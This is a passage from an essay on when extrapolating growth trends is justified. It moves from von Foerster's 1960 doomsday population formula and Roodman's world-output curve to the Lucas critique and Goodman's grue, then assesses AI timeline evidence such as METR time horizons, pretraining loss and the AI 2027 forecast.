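By then the forecast had been wrong about growth for a long time. The formula implies an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which was 1.7% in 1968, 2% in 1977 and 2.5% in 1987. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and was down to about 1.8% by 1987. It fell below the forecast rate in the 1970s, but the population was still larger than forecast and remained so for another fifteen years or so. Comparing population totals hid the change in growth, because the totals mostly reflect past growth.

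Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the latest date within the margin of error, and the other constants stay the same, the formula implies about 33 billion people in November 2026. The actual figure is around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The margin covered uncertainty about the constants, assuming the formula was right, but not the possibility that the formula was wrong. Roodman's range of 16 years either side of 2047 has the same limitation.

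The trend changed because people had fewer children. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and that annual births per thousand people fell from 32 to 16. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that stopping population growth would mean cutting the birth rate to about half, with families of just over two children. They imagined doing this through a deliberate mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Birth rates halved anyway, though population growth hasn't stopped yet, partly because people now live longer. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, although the paper discusses smaller families as a policy.

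### Whether it was a forecast at all

As the predicted date approached, the economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the modelling innovation, early successes and eventual failure of von Foerster's "doomsday" paper in *Science*. Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall had missed the joke. According to Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had discussed the paper with him, von Foerster wanted to show that models in which a population stabilises by itself were hopeless, and that people should act before the planet's limits forced them to. He also thought that past data can't predict a complex system that adapts.

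The text mostly supports Rocha. Its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", and its last section is about how to prevent the outcome. But part of it was serious. Von Foerster and his two colleagues concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would feed everyone for at least three more generations, because it had done so for more than a hundred. Readers at the time also took the mathematics seriously. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described von Foerster as the latest person to cry extinction, with "earnest and scholarly equations".

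In judging the method, von Foerster's intentions matter less than how well his curve fit the data. He had an explanation for the acceleration, two thousand years of data and a small error, and population grew as the curve implied for decades. An entirely serious forecaster would have had the same evidence. The condition in the subtitle would not have helped much, because it only restates the trend, as Roodman's does.

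### Correcting Roodman's starting point

Roodman's curve for gross world product (GWP) has about twenty years left to run, but Davidson checked the part that covers the present while working on his own report. Given data up to 2019, Roodman's model had a median forecast of about 7% growth for 2020. Leaving the pandemic aside, the world economy was growing at about 3.5% a year and frontier economies at about 2%.

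The model's forecast is too high because it depends on the size of the economy and not on the recent growth rate. The economy is now far larger than it was for most of the twentieth century, when growth averaged about 3%, so the model implies that growth should already be well above 3%.

On Roodman's curve, the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/*g*, falls by *B* = 0.55 every year. Ignoring random shocks, the time until growth reaches 30% is therefore:

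years = (1/*g* − 1/0.30) ÷ 0.55

The table gives the result for three starting rates, next to the median dates from Davidson's simulations, which include the shocks.

| Growth in 2020 | Years to 30% growth | Date from the formula | Date from Davidson's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 46 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 85 | 2105 | 2110 or later |

For the last row, Davidson adjusted the model in two ways, both of which he called hacky. Cutting the growth rate to two-sevenths of the model's figure at every step gave a date of 2110. The other adjustment gave dates between 2120 and 2140, depending on an arbitrary setting.

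Starting at 2% instead of 7% makes such a difference because growth accelerates most slowly at first. With *B* at 0.55, growth takes 45 years to get from 2% to 4%, 23 more to reach 8%, 11 to reach 16% and only 5 to reach 30%. Going from 2% to 7% takes about as many doublings of the growth rate as going from 7% to 24%. By starting at 7%, Roodman's model in effect places the world halfway to the growth that transformative AI would bring and leaves out the slower half of the climb.

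The right starting rate is unclear. Roodman's data cover the whole world, so 3.5% is the natural choice, and starting there puts explosive growth in the 2060s or 2070s. Starting at 2% makes more sense for someone who expects population growth and catch-up by poorer countries to fade. Davidson warned that his adjustments could go too far if recent growth was unusually slow, but he trusted the adjusted versions more than the original. That seems right, since the current growth rate is one of the few things in this debate that we know fairly well.

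Adding nineteen more years of data also moved Roodman's date for infinite output from 2031 to 2047. Davidson points out that anyone who relied on this kind of forecast over the past few decades would have been wrong. He also thinks the model can't date the arrival of advanced AI even in principle, because it assumes that the old feedback loop between output and population still works. If AI restores that loop, Roodman's curve may become a reasonable guide to what follows, but forecasting when AI will do that is a separate task.

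### Malthus, *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*

Some well-known forecasts of disaster also relied on extending growth trends, though they didn't all claim the same thing.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that an unchecked population grows exponentially while food production grows only linearly, so poverty and early death must eventually limit population to what the food supply can support. The history blog ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) calls this logic inescapable if the premises are true and there is unlimited time. But Malthus was writing as Britain entered a phase that societies go through once, when death rates have begun to fall and birth rates have not, and he treated its fast population growth as normal. Food production also grew much faster than he assumed, and farmers can already feed the 10.5 billion people expected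 when population peaks later this century.

Malthus's theory describes the world before 1800 better than the world since, which is why Kremer could base his model of the distant past on it. The blog ACOUP questions the theory even for that earlier period, because a plague, an invasion or a better way of farming often arrived before a society reached the largest population it could feed.

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by Paul and Anne Ehrlich, predicted mass famine in the 1970s. Terrible famines did occur in that decade, but none on the scale the book described, and world food production grew faster than population. Eight years before the book, von Foerster and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument, arguing that technology had always kept up. They were right about food but wrong about births. Both forecasts rested on the same rapid population growth. A trend can continue in one respect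 and break in another, and nobody could have worked out which from the population figures alone.

*Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?* (Perry, 2026) describes a bet that Paul Ehrlich made with the economist Julian Simon in 1980. Ehrlich predicted that the prices of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten would rise over the next ten years, and Simon predicted that they would fall. Simon won. The bet covered only one decade of metal prices, so it doesn't settle the argument about scarcity, though people often treat it as if it did. Most of these metals became much more expensive in the 2000s, so Simon might well have lost the same bet twenty years later.

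*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to score. Its researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated population, industry, resources and pollution on a computer. Reinhold's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (Creative Computing, 1976) reports their conclusion that society would probably collapse within a hundred years unless people stopped the growth of population and industrial output. It quotes one of them, Dr. Meadows, as sure that growth would stop and that the choice was about how it would stop.

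*The Limits to Growth* forecast a collapse by the early 2070s unless population and industrial growth stopped, so it hasn't failed yet. Population is on its way to meeting that condition, since its growth rate has more than halved without a collapse or a worldwide plan, but industrial output has kept growing. Critics who say the book predicted a collapse before 2000 are wrong, but its deadline was so distant that nobody could learn much from its record for decades.

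### The record of steady-growth forecasts

The best-known success is the forecast that output per person in the United States will grow by about 2% a year. Someone who made it in 1900, 1950 or 1980 would have been roughly right for decades. Few long-run forecasts in economics have done as well. But economists picked this trend after it had lasted, and picked the country where it lasted best, so its success partly reflects selection.

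The error in a steady-growth forecast also grows more slowly than the error in a hyperbolic one. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, noted that world population was passing four billion and would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at the rate of the time. Keyfitz presented this as what the rate implied, not as a prediction. That rate would have produced about 9.8 billion people today, 18% too many after half a century. Von Foerster's formula, also for world population, was more than 100% too high ten years before the date when it reaches infinity.

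This advantage disappears when growth speeds up. A forecaster in 1870 who extended the world economy's growth rate over the previous fifty years, 0.84% a year, would have predicted that output would grow about three and a half times by 2019. In Roodman's figures it grew about 65 times, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of nearly 19, a worse miss than von Foerster's in 2016. Steady-growth forecasts have done well since 1900 because growth has been steady over that period, and it is hard to tell how much else their record shows.

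There are also very few cases to count, because there is only one world economy and a fifty-year forecast takes fifty years to check. People mostly remember the spectacular failures, since unremarkable forecasts that came true rarely get written about, and this makes extrapolation look worse than it is.

### What changed each time

In each clear failure, a condition that had sustained the trend changed, and the data used to fit the trend showed little or no sign of the change. Malthus's prediction failed because farmers learned to grow far more food on the same land. Von Foerster's formula failed because families began to have fewer children. The curve fitted to world output up to 2000 assumes that extra output still leads to more people, though this had long since stopped being true in rich countries. A close fit measures how well a formula describes the period when the old conditions held,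 so it gives a forecaster almost no evidence about whether those conditions are about to end.

Some people foresaw the slowdown because they looked at families, where the change was happening, instead of total population. *The Numbers Game*, a chapter from science editor John Maddox's 1972 attack on doomsday literature, agreed that population growth could not continue at its current pace, but pointed to signs that social forces would slow the fastest-growing populations within a few decades. That was a much better forecast than the formula's, even though the formula's predictions were still slightly below the actual population at the time. However, this example is chosen with hindsight, since we remember Maddox because he was right.

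Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, places today's forecasts of AI catastrophe in the same tradition as *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, with computer models giving false authority to old fears. But Recht also calls the AI forecasts "design documents, not forecasts", because AI companies are spending trillions of dollars to build what the forecasts describe, whereas nobody was spending on that scale to make world population infinite.

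The earlier failures are a fair warning against confident dates. But AI progress differs from those earlier trends in a way that is at least as important, because it depends on a known condition. As Recht puts it, exponential progress requires exponential spending. Forecasters can track this spending every quarter, unlike the causes of ten thousand years of economic growth, and it can't keep growing much faster than the economy forever.

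## When a trend may be extended into the future

The forecasts that failed did so after a condition behind the trend had changed, which suggests what to check before extending one. Philosophers of science and economists have worked on this problem since at least the 1940s, mostly without growth forecasts in mind. Their work and the record of past forecasts together support six conditions:

1. The forecaster knows what causes the trend.
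2. The forecaster states what that cause depends on, in a form that other people can check.
3. The relationship behind the trend would survive the changes that the forecast describes.
4. The relationship has passed tests on data that nobody used to fit it.
5. The forecast covers a short period compared with the record.
6. Rival models that fit the past equally well give similar forecasts.

### Causes and what they depend on

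A known cause can support a better prediction than a regular record alone, as Halley's Comet shows. Edmond Halley noticed that comets had followed similar paths in 1531, 1607 and 1682, and predicted that the same comet would come back. Adding the average of the two earlier gaps to the last date would have given a return about a year too early. Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues used the law of gravity to calculate how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet, and were wrong by about a month. Because the law of gravity stays the same from one orbit to the next, they could work out how changes in the planets' positions would alter the gap between returns.

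Popper thought social scientists could make predictions with this structure too, as long as they stated the conditions. But Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, pointed out that forecasts from trends hold only if circumstances stay as they are, and that nobody can be certain of having listed every circumstance that matters. No social forecast can therefore fully meet the second condition. It is still reasonable to ask forecasters to name the conditions they know about in a form that people can check before the forecast date. A forecast that world output will keep accelerating "as long as higher incomes lead to larger families" does this, while one that it will keep accelerating "if the long-run pattern continues" does not. A demographer in 1900 could have reported that higher incomes no longer led to larger families in several rich countries.

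### Relationships that survive a change

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain what he called autonomy. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road may find a precise relationship between how far the driver presses the accelerator and the car's top speed. That relationship is good enough for that road, but it will fail on a hill, in a strong headwind or after a mechanic changes the engine. It has little autonomy because it holds only while many other things stay the same. The laws of thermodynamics have a lot of autonomy because they apply to the engine whatever the road conditions.

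A relationship with little autonomy can still fit past data perfectly. Suppose output equals population multiplied by knowledge, and knowledge has always risen by 50% whenever population doubled. A formula that used population alone would then match every past observation. But if population stopped growing and knowledge doubled, output would double while the formula predicted no change.

Roodman's equation makes growth depend only on total output, which works as long as people, machines and ideas all increase with output. Haavelmo called a relationship built by combining others, as this one is, *confluent*. He noted that it can't have more autonomy, meaning the ability to keep holding when conditions change, than the relationships it comes from. When richer families began to have fewer children, the link between output and population that Roodman's equation relies on broke, although output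 kept rising.

The philosopher James Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) develops the same idea under the name invariance. A relationship is invariant under a change if it would still hold after that change. Woodward thinks a relationship can explain something only if it is invariant under at least some interventions. An intervention is a change that someone or something makes to one of the relationship's variables without affecting the outcome in any other way. A barometer usually falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't bring one, so the barometer reading doesn't explain the storm.

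Invariance comes in degrees, which makes it more useful here than Popper's strict division between laws and trends. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, fails when the molecules are packed closely together, but a more complicated equation still works in some of those cases. Someone can use either equation without deciding whether it is a true law, as long as they know the gas will stay within the range where that equation holds.

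Woodward's account also weakens Popper's complaint that there is only one world history. Woodward distinguishes how reliably a relationship holds under interventions from how many things it describes. If only one spring in the universe obeyed a certain equation, the equation could still predict exactly how that spring would respond to being stretched. Likewise, a relationship could hold reliably for the world economy even though there is only one.

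It is hard to test whether a growth relationship would still hold if its inputs changed, because nobody can experiment on the world economy. Kremer's comparison of regions cut off by rising seas comes close to an experiment, but it falls short of Woodward's standard because the larger regions differed in more than population.

### The Lucas critique

From the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, unemployment in many Western countries tended to be lower when inflation was higher. Economists call this relationship the Phillips curve. Many forecasting models of the 1960s and 1970s implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why the relationship would change once a government tried to use it. His model uses output, which tends to be high when unemployment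 is low:

1. Each seller sees the price of their own product but not the general price level. When that price rises, the seller can't tell whether customers want more of the product or whether all prices are rising.
2. Sellers guess that it is partly each, so they produce more whenever inflation is higher than they expected. Output rises above normal by *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation), where *k* is a constant.
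3. As long as average inflation stays the same, so does expected inflation. An economist who plots output against inflation then finds a steady upward line.
4. If the government raises average inflation for good, sellers come to expect it. The gap in step 2 closes and output returns to normal.

For example, let *k* be 0.5 and average inflation 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. Someone extending the line would predict that 6% inflation every year would keep output 2% above normal. But once sellers expect 6% inflation, output returns to normal.

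The slope *k* can also change, because it depends on how much of a price rise sellers attribute to demand for their own product. If a new policy makes inflation harder to predict, sellers attribute less of each price rise to that demand and respond less. In Lucas's model, if inflation surprises and changes in relative prices start out equally variable, tripling the variance of the surprises halves *k*.

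Expectations can matter just as much for investment. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for buying machinery by assuming firms would expect it to be permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit typically available for one year in six could have roughly four and a half times that effect, because firms would hurry to use it before it ended.

Lucas accepted that the econometric models he criticized were good at short-term forecasting and would probably get better. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors, which works if the relationships drift slowly. But he thought this success gave no evidence about the long run, since a model with small errors over the next few months can have arbitrarily large errors over decades. This is a strong reason not to treat a good record of forecasting next year's growth as support for a forecast of growth in 2080.

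The Lucas critique doesn't show how much or how quickly a relationship will change. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Olivier Blanchard studied the Federal Reserve's October 1979 policy change, which was meant to reduce inflation. He found little sign that the new policy had directly changed the Phillips curve by 1982, though it had clearly changed the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. A relationship may therefore hold for several years after a change that could break it.

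Lucas was writing about government policy, while AI would change how people and machines produce things. Haavelmo's version of the argument covers both. For example, Coey doubts that the difficulty of finding ideas will stay the same once AI does the research.

### New data, short horizons and rival curves

A formula with enough adjustable constants will fit almost any past data, so tests on new data are much better evidence than a close fit. But a test only shows how a formula performs under the conditions that held during it. The 1960 population formula stayed close to the actual totals for more than thirty years before it failed badly. The most informative test covers a period in which something important changed, as Roodman's test on the nineteenth century did.

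One reason to keep the horizon short is that errors in the initial estimate of the trend matter more in longer forecasts. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors, with 150 years of data, they account for about 6% of the expected squared error in a ten-year forecast and a third in a 75-year one. They account for more than half if the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

That formula assumes the trend never changes, but Jordan noted that longer forecasts leave more time for conditions to change. Suppose we know only that a trend has lasted 150 years, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in its life. The chance that it lasts another *h* years is then 150 ÷ (150 + *h*), which is 94% for ten years and 67% for the 74 years to 2100. These figures are probably too high for 2% growth, since economists noticed this trend partly because it had lasted. They also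 don't reflect anything we know about AI.

A horizon can also be short in years but long in doublings, as Roodman's is.

Even a perfect record fits more than one pattern, so the record alone can't determine which one to extend. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with his "grue" paradox (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*, 2014). A thing is grue if it is green and examined before 2040, or blue and not examined before 2040. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colours for emeralds first examined from 2040 onwards. In the same way, "American growth is 2% a year until 2040 and 30% afterwards" fits the record as well as "American growth is always 2%".

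Goodman answered that we should project the terms people have projected most often before, which he called entrenched. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Entrenchment doesn't help much with growth either. It would favour a constant growth rate, since economists have projected constant rates for generations, but they formed that habit while people were doing nearly all the research.

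Causes are a better basis for choosing between models. Nobody has a reason to think that new emeralds will turn out blue in 2040, but someone who expects growth to rise can at least name something that might raise it, even if the year is a guess. The condition about rival models must therefore cover only rivals with some reason behind them. Otherwise Goodman's trick would always supply another rival, and no forecast could meet the condition.

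Plausible growth models can give different forecasts, but often only far into the future. Compare steady 2% growth with an S-shaped curve that starts at almost the same rate and levels off at a hundred times today's output. After a century, the S-curve is only 6% lower, so the choice between them matters little for a fifty-year forecast. After three centuries, steady growth has multiplied output about 400-fold and the S-curve only 80-fold. Similar paths can also split sharply, as in Jones and Tonetti's three futures, which look the same for 75 years and then diverge completely.

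### Forecasts that change what people do

Popper used the name "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. His example was a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Traders who believed it would sell on the third day, so prices would fall a day early and the forecast would be wrong.

People's responses to a forecast can also help make it true. Chip-makers treated Moore's law as a timetable and planned their research to keep up with it. Forecasts of transformative AI could hasten its arrival if investors who believe them pay for more data centres, or delay it if governments that believe them restrict development. Forecasters should therefore treat people's response as one of the conditions for extending a trend. Lucas thought this was possible only when the public and the forecaster shared a view of what was coming. That is hard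 to achieve with AI, because experts disagree widely about it.

### How strict the conditions should be

The conditions would rule out some good forecasts if applied strictly. Babylonian astronomers predicted possible eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years without knowing why it existed. They were right because the Moon's orbit is very stable, although they could not have known it would stay that way. Demographers still argue about why families have become smaller, but they can forecast the number of forty-year-olds in 2050 quite well because those people are already alive.

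Anders Sandberg's *Popper vs macrohistory* (2021) similarly argues that Popper's critique goes too far in places, and considers how people might study the long-run future using claims that evidence could disprove.

Extending a trend can also give the best available forecast when nobody can explain the trend. About 2% is probably the best prediction for American growth next year, whatever one thinks of growth theory. But confidence in such a forecast should fall as the horizon gets longer. In a survey of growth experts that Davidson examined, the average forecast was that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year until 2100, and every expert thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. The experts were using one century of data to forecast most of the next. The organisers had shown them growth rates for the twentieth century, but nothing about the longer record or about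 what might cause explosive growth. Davidson thought the experts might have given explosive growth a higher probability if they had been shown more.

A long record and successful tests may be enough to justify forecasting that a trend will continue for a short time. To forecast something outside the record, such as 30% growth, a forecaster has to know the cause of the trend and have reason to think that the relationship will survive the change, however much data there is from slower economies.

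### Five forecasts compared

The table applies the conditions to five forecasts. The population column judges the formula by what people knew in 1960.

| Condition | Halley's Comet returns in 2061 | 1960 population formula, to 2026 | 2% frontier growth, to 2100 | Hyperbolic fit to world output, to 2047 | Growth models with AI as labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cause | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, inside the model |
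| Conditions that people can check | Yes | No | Partly | Partly, and one has failed | Yes |
| Survives the changes forecast | Yes | No | Not if AI does the research | No | Unknown |
| Passed tests on new data | Yes | Not by 1960 | Yes | No | No |
| Short horizon for the record | Yes | In years, not in doublings | For a decade or two | In years, not in doublings | No record to compare |
| Reasonable rivals agree | Yes | No | For a decade or two | No | On direction, not speed |

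The comet meets all six conditions. Masrani quotes a forecast that two moons of Uranus will collide in about a million years. Physical laws can support predictions that distant because so little interferes with the system.

The 1960 formula and the hyperbolic fit to world output have nearly the same weaknesses. Each has a plausible cause, but both use a total in place of the separate relationships that produce it, and both hold only if families keep growing as incomes rise. The hyperbolic fit is a slightly worse forecast because the growth rate it predicts is already higher than the rate in the data.

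The 2% growth forecast is well supported for the next decade or two. It has a good record, and the number of researchers, which probably sustains the growth, can be counted. The forecast is much less well supported for 2100, since even without AI the number of researchers can't keep growing at its past rate for long. It would also have to hold through the automation of research, which has never happened before.

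Growth models that treat AI as labour, by contrast, have a clear mechanism, and economists can check its conditions, such as how many tasks machines do, how easily machines replace workers and how much people invest. But nobody has tested the models on an economy that runs mainly on machine labour. In most of them, growth speeds up when machines do nearly all the work, but the size and timing of the increase vary greatly. It is therefore reasonable to predict that full automation would probably raise growth well above its present rate, though the range of possible rates is wide.

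That prediction has no date because it links faster growth to full automation without giving a time for full automation. Astronomers can date the comet's return because they know the conditions already hold and have good reason to expect them to last. A forecaster of explosive growth has to add two uncertain numbers, the year when machines can do nearly all the work and the delay before growth reaches 30%. The delay is uncertain because it depends heavily on how much people invest in machines.

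Even if the delay were known to be exactly ten years, and full automation could arrive at any time between 2035 and 2100, explosive growth could begin at any time between 2045 and 2110. Narrowing that range means forecasting AI itself, usually by extending trends in computing power, spending or the length of tasks that AI can complete. Those trends have to meet the same six conditions.

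## How to judge arguments about when transformative AI will arrive

An argument that puts a date on transformative AI has to estimate both when AI will have some stated ability and how that ability would affect economic growth. Evidence for the first estimate comes mostly from tests of AI systems and evidence for the second comes from economics, so support for one does not support the other.

### Why past output can't date AI

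Davidson's main objection to predicting AI's arrival from a curve fitted to world output is that extrapolating the curve assumes the old feedback loop between output and population is still running, when it has stopped and capable AI might restart it. The curve describes how growth accelerates while the loop is running, so it is a poor basis for predicting when AI would restart it.

A larger economy can pay for more AI research, but its size is a very weak guide to when transformative AI will arrive. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, while the world economy has grown about 3% a year. Spending on AI has depended far more on what investors expect from it than on the size of the economy.

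The long-run growth curve is also a doubtful guide to growth once AI begins to drive it. The feedback loop behind past growth worked through families having children, and the new one would work through chips, software and factories. Davidson lists several differences that could make growth faster or slower than before. Companies can copy an AI system, and nobody knows how many resources an artificial worker will need compared with a human one, or how quickly research by machines will run into diminishing returns. People may also not want to hand over some tasks.

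Forecasters need evidence about AI itself to judge when transformative AI will arrive, and they now have much more of it than they did when Davidson wrote in 2021.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend comes from METR, which measures AI systems by how long their tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the system should complete half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation:

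1. Human experts do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success *p* for a task that takes people a time *t*. The curve has the form ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β* × ln(*h* ÷ *t*), where *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

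An AI system with a horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. If *β* is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long, which take an expert two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system can replace someone for a working day.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reports that an update in early 2026 found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2025. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, faster than the threefold growth implied by the earlier estimate.

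*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the earlier trend at a doubling every four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

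Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for right answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Similarly, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of ability and found it in all but one, which gave models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike in training. So it is fairly safe to extend the trend to longer software tasks for another year or two, but much less safe to extend it to running a research group or a hospital ward.

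The trend also depends on growing spending. If spending on computing stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still raise effective computing power about 4.5-fold a year, instead of the 11-fold implied by figures from Genewein and colleagues. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective computing power, it would then improve at about 60% of the pace, and progress that would have taken five years would take eight. Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, because an industry that started at 1% of world output would need nearly all of it five years later.

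Forecasters also disagree about which time horizon is the important threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon would mean that AI can replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Earlier in the year, Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Measurement errors matter less. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At the same pace, that correction delays the date by less than six weeks.

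### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses and argued that companies should use them as a shared measure of progress. (Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale.)

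In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it has fallen further in nine months than in the four years before.

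This is a very large upward break, and its cause is uncertain. AI may have begun to speed up AI research. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers another possible explanation in *gw's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model released at the time of the break as two years of research arriving at once. The company may then have used computing power it already had. If so, ordinary human research and a backlog would explain the jump, and the new slope wouldn't last.

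The older figures fit that account quite well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Dividing by such a flat slope makes any recovery look enormous. Since GPT-3.5, the loss has fallen by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the old slope. Someone who thinks the recent fall is a delayed catch-up should use something closer to that number. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is a product of the measurement, and OpenAI's admission that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

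Even if the break is real, it's hard to turn into a date, because nobody knows which abilities come with which loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's loss curve and also warns that loss leaves out the second stage of training.

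The fall in OpenAI's loss has also sped up without a matching break in the indexes of ability kept by Epoch AI and METR. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs. For now, the faster fall in loss is a reason to watch for faster gains in ability, but it isn't evidence that they have happened.

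A forecaster would also want to know what the improvement depends on. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and text collections published each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it about 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, but if the same holds at full size, extending the trend means predicting whether companies can keep finding or making better data, which is a different question from whether AI can think up better designs.

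### The forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

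Their most important evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, and the argument from it runs like this:

1. METR estimated that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.
2. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.
3. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast.
4. Their own model had given this very little chance. Even the most aggressive version, made less than three months earlier, put it below 4% for November.
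5. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027 in the middle case.

Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

The range in step 1 matters a lot, because if Anthropic's true speed-up were 1.3, the same reasoning would put AI's contribution at about 1.2, which would have surprised few people. The range is also hard for outsiders to narrow, so almost nobody can check the forecast's central premise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

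*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that now includes comments on the METR report, offers a rival explanation for the speed-up. It compares OpenAI and Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new level. Anthropic's roughly doubled too, in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for the earlier jump, since they weren't good enough. The later jump might be the same gain from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year late. If so, Anthropic's pace should now hold steady, whereas a feedback loop should make it rise again. Data from 2027 could show which explanation is right.

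Step 5 has its own problem, because a model may well be wrong if it gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event then seems to happen. Keeping only the futures that match the event doesn't fix the model, because those are the futures in which it already had AI improving unusually fast. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop AI R&D from accelerating. But METR (2026) found weaker evidence of acceleration in a direct test in July. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task from a public contest in which people need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents did better than people for the first few thousand dollars at most, and after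 that, money spent on people achieved more. The two strongest models made real improvements, which METR called modest. The task was small and the agents had no human help, and companies have released better models since.

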